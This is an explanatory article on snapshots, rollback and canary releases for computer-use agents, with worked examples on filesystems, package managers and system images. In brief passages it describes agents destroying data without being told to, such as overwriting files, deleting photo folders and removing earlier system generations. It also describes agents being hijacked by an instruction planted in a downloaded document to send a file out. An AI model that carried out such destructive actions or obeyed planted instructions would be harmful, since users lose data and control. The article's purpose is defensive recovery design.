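# Snapshots, rollback and canary releases for computer-use agents

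## What are snapshots, rollback and canary releases, and why use them with computer-use agents?

System administrators and software companies use snapshots, rollback and canary releases to limit the damage when a change to a computer goes wrong. A snapshot preserves stored data as it was at one moment. Rollback returns a system, or part of it, to an earlier state or version. A canary release gives a new version to a small share of users or machines first, so that a fault reaches few of them before someone notices it.

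A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by clicking, typing, running commands and calling online services. It works on real machines, often with nobody watching, and it makes mistakes. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of how such agents behave after errors, gives the example of an agent that finishes organising a directory but silently overwrites files the user wanted to keep. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, its Claude model accidentally stopped a long-running screen recording during the first public demonstrations, and all the footage was lost.

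These practices are well established for ordinary software, but much less so for agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still asking industry to what extent "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of unwanted agent actions were in use.

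### How a computer-use agent works

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, called the harness. The model never touches the machine directly. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, the user gives a task and the model requests an action, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at certain pixel coordinates or typing a line of text. The harness performs the action and sends back the result, which the model uses to decide what to do next. The cycle repeats, with no need for the user to step in, until the model reports that it has finished.

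One reply can contain several actions, enough to complete a whole multistep operation, so Anthropic advises developers who want a person to approve risky steps to put the check before each action. Claude also sometimes assumes an action succeeded and continues without checking the result. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate the computer by writing code, and one piece of code can combine many actions and loops, so a short script can delete a thousand files as easily as one.

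An agent can change local state, which includes the files, installed software, settings and running programs on the machine it uses. It can also change remote state, which includes online accounts and services such as email, calendars and company databases on other people's computers. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for saving and restoring the state around an agent, makes the same distinction. Local files and processes can be copied, but remote state can be reached only through the operations the service offers, which may not include an undo.

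Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a Windows laptop. The agent permanently deletes a photo folder it takes for duplicates, upgrades a driver (the software that lets Windows use a piece of hardware), and emails a file to the wrong person.

### Snapshots, backups and checkpoints

SNIA's *snapshot*, a dictionary entry from a storage industry body, defines the term as "a point in time copy of a defined collection of data". Many systems make a snapshot by freezing the existing data in place and writing later changes elsewhere on the same disk, a method called copy-on-write. Such snapshots are quick to take, but they are lost if the laptop is stolen. A backup is a separate copy that survives the loss of the original storage. Either could restore the photo folder if it was made before the deletion, but only the backup would help if the disk also failed.

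A checkpoint is a saved point in an agent's work from which the agent can resume. It may include the conversation, the files, the running programs, or only some of these, and people easily assume it includes more than it does. The conversation and the machine have separate state in OpenAI's interface, so continuing a conversation does not restore a browser session or a login. Guo and colleagues point out that rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update either. If the laptop's owner rewound only the conversation to before the deletion, the photos would still be missing, and the agent would no longer have a record of deleting them.

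A technically perfect snapshot can also preserve bad work. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the examples of a document that failed validation and a plan with outdated assumptions. A snapshot taken five minutes after the deletion would restore the laptop exactly as it was then, without the photos.

### Rollback and the recovery boundary

"Rollback" commonly means either returning stored data to an earlier point in time, as in NetApp's *Snapshot terminology*, or returning a program to its previous version. With agents, it is easy to roll back the program and believe one has also restored the data. If a company replaces a faulty version of its tidying agent with last month's version, the next job will be safer, but the photos deleted in the last job will still be gone.

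Rollback also differs from rolling forward, where engineers fix the new version by releasing a newer one, and from compensation, where a later action offsets an effect that nobody can reverse. For example, a refund compensates for a payment but doesn't undo it.

Every rollback has a recovery boundary, which separates the state it restores from the state it leaves alone. Windows has two built-in tools with different boundaries. Microsoft's *System Restore* reverses software installations, driver updates and changes to system settings without affecting personal files. On the laptop, it would undo the driver upgrade but leave the photo folder missing. The newer tool, described in Microsoft's *Point-in-time restore for Windows*, restores apps, settings and files together, so it would undo the driver upgrade and recover the photos. It would also discard every other change made since the restore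 point, including any letter the owner wrote.

Neither tool can unsend the email. The file is now in a stranger's mailbox, which is an external effect, meaning a consequence outside the recovery boundary. The owner can ask the stranger to delete the file and can change any password it contained. If the mail program keeps its records on the laptop, a full restore might also remove the owner's copy of the sent message, which is the evidence of where the file went.

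People differ on which repair they would want. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) had 230 people compare 1,130 pairs of plans for repairing harm caused by an agent. They generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. In the laptop example, that favours restoring the one folder from a backup over rolling back the whole machine. But when two people rated the same pair, they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because of this low agreement, and because participants judged written scenarios rather than the loss of their own photos, building one fixed preference into every agent would be rash.

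### Recovery point and recovery time

Recovery is measured by its recovery point, which determines how much recent work is lost, and its recovery time, which is how long restoring takes. Organisations set a target for each. *Disaster Recovery (DR) objectives*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, defines the recovery point objective as the longest acceptable time since the last point from which data can be recovered. It defines the recovery time objective as the longest acceptable delay between a service's interruption and its return.

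If a machine saves a restore point every *T* hours and a disk fails, the owner loses at most *T* hours of work, and about *T*/2 on average if failures come at random moments. That sum assumes that the owner notices at once, which is reasonable for a dead disk and much less so for an agent's quiet error. People go on working after an error that they have not seen. A full rollback then discards everything between the last good restore point and the moment of restoring:

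work lost = time of restoring − time of last good restore point

Say the laptop saves a restore point at 9 a.m. on Monday and another on Tuesday morning. The agent deletes the photos at 3 p.m. on Monday, and the owner notices at 8 p.m. on Tuesday. Tuesday's restore point doesn't include the photos, so the owner has to go back to Monday's and loses 35 hours of changes.

These intervals are realistic. Microsoft's notice to administrators, *Point-in-time restore for Windows is generally available*, gives the default as one restore point a day, kept for up to 72 hours, or less if the disk runs short of space. An owner who first opens the photo folder on Friday will find no restore point that contains it. The tool also does not cover other volumes, so it cannot restore photos on a second drive. Vargas (2026), in *Point-in-time restore for Windows 11 is now generally available*, promises recovery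 in minutes instead of hours, but that does not include the time it takes to work out what the agent did and when.

### Canary releases, and three separate jobs

Canary releases are named after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run online services, defines canarying as putting a change into only part of a service for a limited time and evaluating how it does there. The part with the change is called the canary, and the rest is the control. Engineers stop the release and roll it back if the canary does clearly worse than the control, and extend it to more of the service if the two perform similarly.

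A canary release reduces the number of people affected by a faulty version. In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests. If it is released to everybody, 20% of all requests fail. If it is released to 5% of users, 1% fail (0.05 × 0.20). This calculation assumes that load is even and that finding the fault and rolling back take about as long either way, so in this model the canary doesn't speed up the repair.

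The technique most similar to a canary release is an A/B test, which also gives two groups different versions and compares the results. An A/B test measures which of two working versions does better, while a canary release checks whether the new version is broken. *Canary Release*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's site, adds that an A/B test can need days to reach statistical significance, whereas a canary rollout should finish within minutes or hours.

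Suppose a company runs the tidying agent on 1,000 laptops, one job on each, and a new version deletes a wanted photo folder in a fifth of its jobs. Releasing it to every laptop would destroy 200 folders. Releasing it first to a canary group of 50 would destroy about 10, if the company notices the problem before widening the release. The other 190 owners would keep their folders, but the ten would still need a snapshot or a backup to recover theirs. A person with one laptop cannot run a canary, and benefits only if the supplier ran one.

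Protecting against a bad change means preventing the error, limiting how many people or machines it reaches, and repairing it afterwards. Canary releases limit the error's reach, and rollback repairs it.

Prevention happens before the agent acts. Google's *Computer use* guide for Gemini developers describes a safety system that can label a proposed action as allowed, needing the user's confirmation, or blocked. OpenAI tells developers to keep users in control of purchases, data transmission and destructive changes. In the email example, only prevention would have kept the file private on this laptop.

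Prevention also fails, sometimes in cases where nobody could have expected it to work. Li and colleagues describe an agent that downloads what appears to be a routine update from a vendor's official server. Attackers have taken over the server and signed a malicious update with a stolen certificate. Each step looks safe to the agent, but the machine becomes part of a network of hijacked computers that attacks others.

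| Practice | Job | Deleted photo folder | Upgraded driver | Misdirected email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before risky actions | Prevent | Helps if the owner checks the folder | Helps if the owner objects to the upgrade | Helps if the owner spots the wrong address |
| Canary release of a new agent version | Limit | Fewer laptops lose photos | Fewer laptops get the driver | Fewer files go astray |
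| System Restore | Repair | No | Yes | No |
| Point-in-time restore | Repair | Yes, if on the Windows volume | Yes | No |
| Separate backup of personal files | Repair | Yes | No | No |
| Rewinding the agent's conversation only | None of the three | No | No | No |

### Mistakes, hostile content and attackers

So far, the harm to the laptop has come from the agent's own mistake, and nobody intended it. The same three changes could have happened in two other ways.

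Someone might have misled the agent during a harmless task. For example, a document in the downloads folder could contain a line telling any AI system that reads it to send a certain file to a certain address. NIST calls this agent hijacking, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions into data that an agent may read, causing it to take harmful actions its user never intended.

An attacker might also be the person using the agent, either a legitimate user with a harmful aim or an intruder with a stolen password. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, separates this kind of misuse from hijacking. In cases of misuse, the safety question is whether the agent should refuse the person giving the orders, rather than whether it can resist an instruction planted on the screen.

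Google and NIST classify the risks of computer-use agents differently. According to The Decoder's *New Google model to autonomously control browsers and mobile apps*, Google lists intentional misuse, unexpected model behaviour and hostile instructions on the web. NIST lists hostile data, models with a deliberately hidden flaw, and uncompromised models that still cause harm. Its request excludes the use of agents for cyberattacks.

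The cause matters as much as the damage for recovery. If the agent made a mistake, the owner can restore the photos and give it clearer instructions. The same restore works after a hijacking. But if the hostile document reached the disk before the restore point, it will still be there, and the agent may read it again on its next run. An intruder still has the password after any restore, and may also be able to delete the restore points.

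In the chapter *Design for Recovery*, Google engineers Joyner, McCune and colleagues warn that cleaning up too early can tip off an intruder, and that rolling back software can reopen security holes the newer version had closed. The laptop's driver upgrade may have closed such a hole. They also note that attackers may imitate accidental errors. An owner who finds an empty photo folder and an odd message among the sent mail cannot tell from these alone which of the three causes is responsible, and would do well to check what the agent read and who gave it the task before restoring anything.

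## How does a filesystem snapshot work, and what does it save?

The filesystem is the part of an operating system that organises a disk into files and folders. When someone deletes a file, the filesystem normally just marks its space as free, and new data may overwrite the old contents at any time. A snapshot protects the old contents from being overwritten and records where everything was, so the laptop's owner could still open the photo folder as it was before the agent deleted it.

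### Copy-on-write, step by step

A filesystem divides the disk into blocks of equal size, often 4 KB, so a 4 MB photo fills about a thousand of them. Other blocks hold pointers, which are the disk addresses of the blocks that make up each file. The blocks form a tree, with a root at the top, the contents of the files at the bottom, and layers of pointers in between. The filesystem can find everything on the disk by following pointers down from the root.

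Hitz, Lau and Malcolm, in *File System Design for an NFS File Server Appliance*, describe how their filesystem, WAFL, uses this tree. Say a program changes a block called D:

1. WAFL writes the new version, D′, to an unused block and leaves D alone.
2. The pointer to D is now out of date, so WAFL writes a new copy of the pointer block, with the address of D′ in it.
3. It does the same for the block above that one, and so on up to the root.
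4. It writes the new root last. Until then, the old root still leads to a complete set of old data.

Doing all this for every small change would be slow, so WAFL collects hundreds of requests and writes them together.

To take a snapshot, WAFL duplicates the root. At first both roots lead to the same blocks. WAFL copies no files, so a snapshot of 100 GB takes about as long as one of 1 GB. When D′ later replaces D, the live root leads to D′ while the snapshot's root still leads to D. An older filesystem, Episode, copied its whole index of files for each snapshot. Hitz and colleagues calculate that on a 10 GB disk this would take 320 MB per snapshot, so ten snapshots would fill almost a third of the disk even if no files had changed.

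Any recent changes still in memory must be written to disk before the snapshot is taken. According to *Subvolumes*, part of the manual for the Linux filesystem Btrfs, this can take some time, but the snapshot itself is then instantaneous.

The filesystem can reuse a block only when neither the live files nor any snapshot refers to it. WAFL keeps a row of bits for each block, one for the live files and one for each snapshot, and deleting a file clears only the live-file bit. In *B-trees, Shadowing, and Clones*, Rodeh replaces the bits with a count of the pointers to each block. Two bytes per block are enough for about 64,000 copies of the tree, compared with 16 under WAFL's method. The developers of Btrfs based their design on this work.

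The Eclectic Light Company's *Take control of snapshots* (2026), a guide for Mac users, gives an example. A file occupies four blocks when the Mac takes a snapshot. The user then changes two of them, so the disk now holds six blocks. If the user deletes the file, only the two new blocks become free, because the snapshot still uses the original four.

This could mislead an agent told to free up 10 GB. It could delete 10 GB of files, find the free space unchanged, and keep deleting.

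### A worked example

For example, suppose a 100 GB disk holds 60 GB of files on a copy-on-write filesystem such as ZFS. After a snapshot, the owner edits a video and overwrites 2 GB. The agent then deletes a 5 GB photo folder. The figures below leave out the pointer blocks, which take up far less space than the files.

| Step | Live files | Old data held only for the snapshot | Free space |
|---|---|---|---|
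| Snapshot taken | 60 GB | 0 GB | 40 GB |
| Owner overwrites 2 GB of video | 60 GB | 2 GB | 38 GB |
| Agent deletes 5 GB of photos | 55 GB | 7 GB | 38 GB |
| Then either: owner copies the photos back | 60 GB | 7 GB | 33 GB |
| Or: owner rolls back the whole disk | 60 GB | 0 GB | 40 GB |

Overwriting the same 2 GB of video a second time would use no more space, since no snapshot refers to the version in between. Copying the photos back from the snapshot keeps the edited video, but the disk holds two copies of the photos until someone deletes the snapshot. Rolling back makes the snapshot's tree the live one again, which is almost instant and needs no extra space, but the owner loses the video edit.

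Linux's Logical Volume Manager (LVM) and Windows use a different method, which their documentation also calls copy-on-write. Before the first change to each block, the system copies the old contents to a separate snapshot area, as SUSE's *LVM volume snapshots* explains. It then writes the new data in the original place. Overwriting the 2 GB of video therefore means reading 2 GB of old data, writing it to the snapshot area, and writing 2 GB of new data. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Device-mapper snapshot support*, the system saves the old data separately for each snapshot, so three snapshots would need three copies.

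With this method, deleting a file does free its space. LVM copies the old contents to the snapshot area only if something new overwrites them. But the area can fill up, most likely when an agent has done a lot of damage. SUSE suggests making the area about 10% of the size of the volume, and Red Hat's *Snapshot of logical volumes* estimates that a volume that rarely changes needs 3–5%. On the 100 GB disk, a 10% area would hold 10 GB. If an agent overwrote 12 GB, LVM would invalidate the whole snapshot unless the administrator had turned on automatic enlargement, which is off by default.

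### What different systems capture, and how to restore from them

A volume is a section of storage that the operating system treats as a separate drive. Most systems take snapshots of whole volumes, but some use smaller units.

| System | What one snapshot captures | Restoring one file | Restoring everything captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFS | One filesystem or volume | Copy it from a hidden snapshot folder | Run the rollback command |
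| Btrfs | One subvolume | Copy it from the snapshot, which looks like a folder | Use the snapshot in place of the subvolume |
| LVM | One logical volume | Open the snapshot as a drive and copy the file | Merge the snapshot into the volume |
| Apple's APFS | One volume | Open the snapshot as a drive, or use Time Machine | Restart in Recovery mode and choose the snapshot |
| Windows Volume Shadow Copy | One volume, or a set of up to 64 | Copy it from the shadow copy | Run the revert command (Windows Server) |
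| Linux overlay filesystem | No separate snapshot: a read-only lower layer keeps the original | Remove the changed copy from the upper layer | Discard the upper layer |

One ZFS disk pool usually contains many filesystems, since they are simple to create. According to Debian's *zfsconcepts*, each has its own snapshots, which users can browse in the .zfs/snapshot folder. An administrator can therefore give an agent's workspace its own filesystem and roll it back without changing anything else.

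A Btrfs subvolume looks like an ordinary folder and can sit inside another subvolume. But a snapshot of the outer subvolume leaves out the inner one and shows an empty folder in its place. Someone who finds that folder after an incident could easily think the agent had emptied it. Btrfs and LVM snapshots are also writable by default, so an agent with sufficient permissions could damage both the saved and live versions. Only a read-only snapshot prevents ordinary edits to the saved files.

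Time Machine, Apple's backup program for the Mac, takes a snapshot of the startup disk about every hour and keeps it for 24 hours, according to Apple's *About Time Machine local snapshots*. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) found a supported way to roll back a whole volume only for the current Data volume, which holds the user's files, and not for external drives. When two people asked ChatGPT how to roll back a volume, it gave them a command that does not exist. An agent that offers to reverse its own deletion might make the same mistake, so the owner should test the restore procedure before needing it.

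Several other tools use the Windows service, including System Restore, which could reverse the laptop's driver upgrade. On file servers, the service also lets users recover deleted or changed files without an administrator's help, according to Microsoft's *Volume Shadow Copy Service (VSS)*. Only Windows Server includes the command that reverts an entire volume.

An overlay filesystem combines two folder trees so that they look like one. Brown's *Overlay Filesystem* describes a lower layer, which can be read-only, and an upper layer that receives every change. When a program first opens a lower file for writing, the system copies the whole file to the upper layer. If a program deletes a lower file, the system hides it with a marker in the upper layer, so an agent can appear to delete every photo while the originals stay untouched. Overlays suit short jobs where someone can inspect the upper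 layer afterwards and throw it away. They are less suitable for very large files, because changing one byte of a 10 GB file copies all 10 GB, where ZFS would write only a few blocks.

### A database in the middle of a write

A snapshot can catch a program halfway through its work. Suppose an online shop sells a teapot, and its database has to reduce the stock from 2 to 1 and add an order. A snapshot taken between these steps contains the lower stock figure but no order.

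This snapshot is crash-consistent: it contains what the disk would have held after a sudden power cut. Databases usually write their intended changes to a log first so that they can recover from a power cut. When the shop opens the restored database, the database reads the log and either completes the sale or cancels it. Filesystems can recover similarly. WAFL saves a complete tree at least every ten seconds, returns to the latest one after a crash, and then repeats any later requests from a log in battery-backed memory.

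Crash consistency doesn't protect data that a program hasn't yet passed to the operating system. According to Void Linux's *zfs-snapshot*, a ZFS snapshot includes every change made by system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) that finished before the snapshot, so an order that exists only in the shop program's memory is missing. A simpler program with no log may also leave a half-written file that it can't reopen. Microsoft's *What Is Volume Shadow Copy Service?* notes that, before the service existed, Windows snapshots often contained corruption from "torn writes", where only part of a change had reached the disk.

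An application-consistent snapshot avoids this by involving the program. In Windows, a program such as a database supplies a component called a writer, and the process works like this:

1. The service tells each writer to prepare. The database completes its open transactions and moves waiting data from memory to disk.
2. The programs stop writing, although they can still read. This pause may last no more than 60 seconds.
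3. The service freezes the filesystem and creates the snapshot, which may take no more than ten seconds.
4. The programs start writing again. In some cases, the service and the programs then correct the new snapshot, undoing transactions that were incomplete when the service created it, before it becomes read-only.

If a step in creating a snapshot takes too long, Windows can abandon the attempt, and the backup program can try again. A harness that takes a snapshot before every task should therefore check that the snapshot succeeded before starting the agent.

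A crash-consistent snapshot is enough for ordinary documents and photos that nobody is editing. An application-consistent snapshot is safer for a working database because recovering the database then depends less on its log. Both kinds also save the effects of bad instructions, so a snapshot taken after the agent has deleted every order will contain no orders.

Large databases often keep their data on one volume and their log on another, and the two snapshots must show the same moment. If the system captures the log at 12:00:00 and the data at 12:00:05, and the teapot sale begins at 12:00:03, the saved data may contain half a sale that is missing from the saved log. The database then cannot complete or cancel the sale. As Redmond Channel Partner's *Freeze Frame* (2004) explains, the Windows service holds back writes across several volumes to keep database files and logs in step. ZFS can capture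 a filesystem and all those beneath it in one operation, which either succeeds for all of them or creates no snapshots, according to Oracle's *Overview of ZFS Snapshots*. With Btrfs, each subvolume needs a separate snapshot, so someone who splits a database across two subvolumes has to stop the database before taking the snapshots.

### What a snapshot leaves out

A filesystem snapshot doesn't include the computer's memory, so it omits unsaved changes to a document, running programs and open browser sessions. Saving those requires a different kind of checkpoint. Windows snapshots also omit paging files, which hold data that did not fit in memory.

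A snapshot also leaves out other volumes, such as external drives and sometimes a second volume on the same disk, unless someone captures them separately. The Eclectic Light Company advises Mac users to move large files, such as virtual machine disks, to a volume without snapshots, because each snapshot would otherwise keep their old data. This saves space, but an agent working inside such a virtual machine would have no Mac snapshot to restore from.

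Files on a network drive are stored on another computer, so a snapshot of the laptop doesn't contain them. The other computer may keep its own snapshots. WAFL, a filesystem for file servers, puts a hidden .snapshot subdirectory in every directory, from which users can copy back files they deleted by accident.

Folders that synchronise with a cloud service are riskier. If the agent deletes a photo from one, the synchronising program treats this as an ordinary change and may delete the online copy, then the copies on the owner's phone and other computers. Rolling back the laptop doesn't reverse those deletions. The program might upload the restored photo, or it might delete it again to match the online folder. The owner would do better to pause synchronisation before rolling back and look in the service's deleted-files folder. Some services also keep only a placeholder on the laptop until the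 user opens a file, in which case the snapshot doesn't contain the photo.

A snapshot also lacks anything created after it was taken. If the owner imports new photos at noon and the agent deletes them at one, a snapshot from nine that morning can't restore them.

A snapshot shares every unchanged block with the live files instead of making an extra copy. Twenty snapshots of an unchanged photo therefore depend on a single copy of it, and one bad area of the disk can damage them all.

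### Restoring a whole volume or only some files

Rolling back a whole volume discards the owner's work since the snapshot along with the agent's, because the filesystem does not distinguish between them. In the worked example, the lost work included the video edit.

A rollback can undo more than the owner expects. If all of a Linux system is in one Btrfs subvolume, rolling it back also reverts the databases and log files, including any log of what the agent did. Administrators can avoid this by giving logs and databases their own subvolumes. On some server storage, several volumes share one LUN, a unit of storage that the server treats as a single disk. Microsoft warns that using its fast LUN recovery method to restore one of these volumes reverts all the others.

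A rollback can also be hard to reverse. APFS deletes every snapshot later than the one the user chooses. According to OpenZFS's *zfs-rollback* (2022), ZFS refuses to go back past the latest snapshot unless the user agrees to destroy the later ones. An owner who goes back to Monday's snapshot and then realises that Tuesday's was also good can no longer use it. On ZFS, a safer first step is to make a clone, a writable copy of a snapshot. Creating one is nearly instantaneous and uses no extra space at first, and the owner can examine it without changing the live files or the other snapshots.

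Copying selected files out of a snapshot avoids most of these losses. The owner opens the snapshot, finds the photo folder and copies it back, and the edited video stays as it is. People in the study by Li and colleagues generally preferred this kind of quick, narrow repair. If the owner has also changed a file since the snapshot, it is best to restore the old version under a new name and compare the two, so the repair doesn't overwrite good work.

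To restore only selected files, someone has to know which ones the agent changed, which is easy for one missing folder but much harder after a script has edited thousands of files. Some files also need to be restored together. Restoring a database file without its log, or a photo library's catalogue without its photos, can leave a combination that never existed at any one time. Copying a file out of a snapshot may also lose data. Some Mac apps save earlier versions of a document alongside it, and The Eclectic Light Company found that copying the document out of a snapshot loses all of those versions, while rolling back the whole volume preserves them.

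For most accidents on a personal computer, copying back the affected files is the better first choice. Rolling back the whole volume makes more sense when the agent's changes are too widespread to list, or when the volume contains little except the agent's work.

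## How do package managers, system images and infrastructure code return a machine to an earlier version?

Copying one file back from a snapshot can restore a photo, but a program usually has many files in different folders and shares some of them with other programs. An old file copied back on its own may not work with the newer ones. Package managers, system images and infrastructure code can avoid this by returning a whole set of software to an earlier version together.

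Suppose the online teapot shop runs on a Linux server, and its owner asks an agent to update the software. The agent upgrades the database program, and the shop stops working.

### How an upgrade can stop halfway

Most Linux systems install software through a package manager, such as Debian's apt, which downloads programs in bundles called packages. Di Cosmo, Zacchiroli and Trezentos (2008), in *Package Upgrades in FOSS Distributions*, divide an upgrade into these steps:

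1. The user, or here the agent, asks for a package.
2. The package manager works out which other packages it needs.
3. It downloads them.
4. It unpacks the new files, usually over the old ones.
5. It runs scripts that came with the packages, some before unpacking and some after, to set up the software on this particular machine.

A lost connection at step 3 does little harm because nothing on the machine has changed. If step 4 fails, the package manager can undo the unpacking because it has a list of the files involved. But it can't reliably reverse a script that fails in the middle. The scripts usually run with administrator rights and can change anything on the machine, and no general method can predict everything a script will do.

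Ubuntu's manual for dpkg, the program that installs packages for apt on Debian and Ubuntu, lists "half-installed" and "half-configured" among the possible package states. A harness that stops any command after ten minutes could leave a package in either state.

Even during a successful upgrade, some programs may temporarily stop working. *Nix* (Dolstra, de Jonge and Visser, 2004) gives the example of a library, a file of code that several programs share. If the package manager replaces the library first, programs that need the old version may fail until it replaces them too.

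An upgrade can also finish without an error and still not work. Di Cosmo and colleagues describe a network service that restarts normally after an upgrade but refuses every connection. Such a fault may go unnoticed for weeks or months, and by then the owner may have deleted the pre-upgrade snapshot to free up space.

### How Nix and Guix switch between versions

*Functional Package Management with Guix* (2013) traces these problems to how apt and similar tools change the installed system in place. Nix, a package manager that Dolstra and colleagues designed, never changes a package after installing it. It puts each version in a separate folder and changes only which versions the user sees.

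Each folder's name begins with a hash, a string of characters calculated from data so that different data practically always gives a different string. Nix calculates it from everything that went into building the package, including the source code, the build settings and the other packages it needs, so two builds of the same version with different libraries get different folders. The *Profiles* page of the current Nix manual gives the example of Subversion, a program that tracks changes to files. Version 1.1.2 is in a folder whose name starts with 5mq2, and version 1.1.3 is in one that starts with dpmv.

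Each program contains the full paths of the libraries it uses, so the old version of Subversion still finds its old library after the new one is installed. Nix also searches each finished package for the hashes in these paths to identify its dependencies, including any the developer forgot to declare.

Nobody wants to type these long paths, so Nix creates a folder of links to the programs in use. Each new version of this folder is a numbered generation, and a profile is a user's series of generations. When a user on generation 42 upgrades Subversion and adds Firefox, Nix works like this:

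1. It builds or downloads the new packages into their own folders.
2. It creates a new folder of links, containing the new Subversion, Firefox and everything else from generation 42.
3. It labels this folder generation 43.
4. It changes one link, which marks the current generation, from 42 to 43.

The last step is atomic, meaning it happens completely or not at all. If the power fails during the first three steps, the user still has all of generation 42. To roll back, Nix points the link at 42 again, which takes only a moment because it doesn't reinstall anything.

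GNU Guix is a separate package manager built on the same idea. According to *Invoking guix package*, every transaction creates a new profile and leaves the earlier generations available. Guix can also return to an earlier version of itself, which is useful if an upgrade breaks the tool that would perform the rollback.

An ordinary profile holds only one user's programs, but two Linux systems, NixOS and Guix System, extend the method to the whole machine. The administrator writes one description of the accounts, services and packages the machine should have. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) explains that applying this description is also atomic, and that users can return to an older generation of the system. According to the NixOS Wiki, NixOS lists its earlier generations in the boot menu, so the owner can choose one even if the current system doesn't start.

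The earlier generations take up disk space. Nix deletes a package only when no generation refers to it, so an administrator has to delete old generations first to free that space. One command can do both. An agent asked to free up space on the shop's server might run that command correctly and remove every earlier version the owner could have returned to.

### Replacing the whole system

An immutable system image is an operating system shipped as one read-only version and replaced as a whole. The developers test its programs together, and every machine with the image gets the same programs.

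The tool bootc, which shares much of its code with the older rpm-ostree, downloads a new system image next to the running one and adds it to the machine's list of bootable systems. The new image takes effect at the next restart. According to the bootc manual, the rollback command only changes the order of that list, and it discards any upgrade waiting for a restart.

SUSE's transactional-update command builds the new version on the machine itself, using the Btrfs snapshots described earlier. It makes a writable snapshot of the running system, installs the changes there, makes the snapshot read-only, and sets it as the system to start next. openSUSE's *High Level Concept* describes the last step as atomic. If the power fails before that step, the machine starts the old, unchanged system.

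According to SUSE, each run of the command starts from the currently running system, so a second run before a restart doesn't include the changes from the first. If an agent installs a database in one run and a backup tool in the next, the restarted server will have the backup tool but no database, even though both runs reported success. To keep both changes, the agent has to restart between runs or use the option that continues from the latest snapshot.

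ChromeOS and Android phones use two slots that can each hold a complete copy of the operating system. The device runs from one slot and writes the update into the other, so the owner can keep working. According to the Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates*, the updater then reads back everything it wrote and checks it against the expected hash before setting the device to start from the new slot.

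### What happens when the new version doesn't start

ChromeOS stores three values for each slot, according to Chromium's *Disk format*: a priority, the number of tries remaining, and a flag that shows whether the system has ever started successfully from that slot. It gives a new version six tries, according to Chromium's *File System/Autoupdate*. The table shows what happens if the old system is in slot A and a faulty update arrives in slot B.

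| Moment | Slot A (old) | Slot B (new) | Next start |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the update | Priority 1, successful | Priority 0 | A |
| Update finished | Priority 1, successful | Priority 2, 6 tries left | B |
| First start fails | Priority 1, successful | Priority 2, 5 tries left | B |
| Sixth start fails | Priority 1, successful | Priority 2, 0 tries left | A, once the firmware has set B's priority to 0 |

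The firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system, subtracts a try before it starts slot B, so a system that freezes immediately still uses up a try. If slot B has an invalid signature, the firmware skips it without using the remaining tries. If slot B starts properly, the new system marks it as successful and the firmware stops counting tries.

Android devices usually allow three tries at starting a new version, according to the Android Open Source Project. Many Linux machines can do the same with systemd, the program that starts and manages their services. systemd's *Automatic Boot Assessment* describes a counter in the name of the file with the instructions for starting each version. The name ends in "+3" at first, then "+2-1" when the first attempt begins, and "+0-3" when the third begins. If that attempt also fails, the machine tries the next newest version.

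Automatic rollback depends on what counts as a successful start. ChromeOS requires only that its update program can launch. Before an update, Android marks the running slot as successful even if the phone's interface keeps crashing, because the phone can still receive a version that fixes the crash. These rules keep a device repairable, but they would not trigger a rollback for the teapot shop if the server started normally and the database refused connections.

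Administrators can add their own tests, called health checks. Greenboot, a tool for systems that use rpm-ostree, runs these checks as scripts each time the machine starts. If a required check fails, Greenboot runs other scripts that try to correct the problem, then restarts the machine. After several failures, it returns the machine to the previous version (Red Hat, 2024). With systemd, a check can wait until a minute after someone has logged in and opened a program. The shop's owner could add a check that looks up a known order in the database, which would catch the refused connections.

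Such checks work best on a version's first start. If a new version fails where the old one worked, the update is the likely cause. On machines with the newer boot software, openSUSE's *health-checker* therefore tries a new version several times and then switches to another. If the failing version has worked before, the tool restarts the machine once more and then opens an emergency command line for a person. So if an agent damages a database on a server that has worked for weeks, the tool won't roll back the system, and a rollback wouldn't repair the database anyway.

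Automatic rollback can also fail. One administrator reported on an openSUSE mailing list that the health checker on some machines had hit an error when it tried to set an older snapshot as the default. The administrator recovered most of the machines by returning them to a working snapshot.

Two slots hold only two versions. Once the new system has started successfully, ChromeOS may overwrite the other slot with the next update, so this method can't undo a fault noticed two updates later. Flatcar, a Linux system for servers, can similarly return to the version in its other slot, but not to an arbitrary version number.

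### What a system rollback leaves as it is

On Linux, programs are mostly in a folder called /usr, settings for the whole machine in /etc, and databases and logs in /var. Personal files are in /home. Di Cosmo and colleagues found it especially hard to decide whether a rollback should include /var. Installation scripts often change files there, which is a reason to roll it back, but doing so would also remove the latest orders and log entries.

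Most image-based systems leave /var unchanged when they roll back. bootc's *Filesystem* explains that all installed versions of the system share one /var, and that going back to an older database program should not change the database.

| What the administrator rolls back | Programs | Settings | Databases and logs | Personal files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Nix or Guix profile | That user's packages | No | No | No |
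| A NixOS or Guix System generation | Yes | Those in the system description | No | No |
| A bootc image | Yes | /etc returns to its earlier state | No | No |
| A transactional-update snapshot | Yes | Those saved in the snapshot | No | No |
| A ChromeOS slot | Yes | Those built into the system | No | No |

During an upgrade, bootc applies the administrator's changes in /etc to the new version's default settings. Red Hat's *Performing rollbacks from an updated operating system* warns that a rollback instead returns /etc to its state under the previous version, and advises copying any changed file to /var first. Red Hat's documentation once stated that a rollback preserves /etc, until someone reported the error in *Performing rollbacks reverts changes to /etc*.

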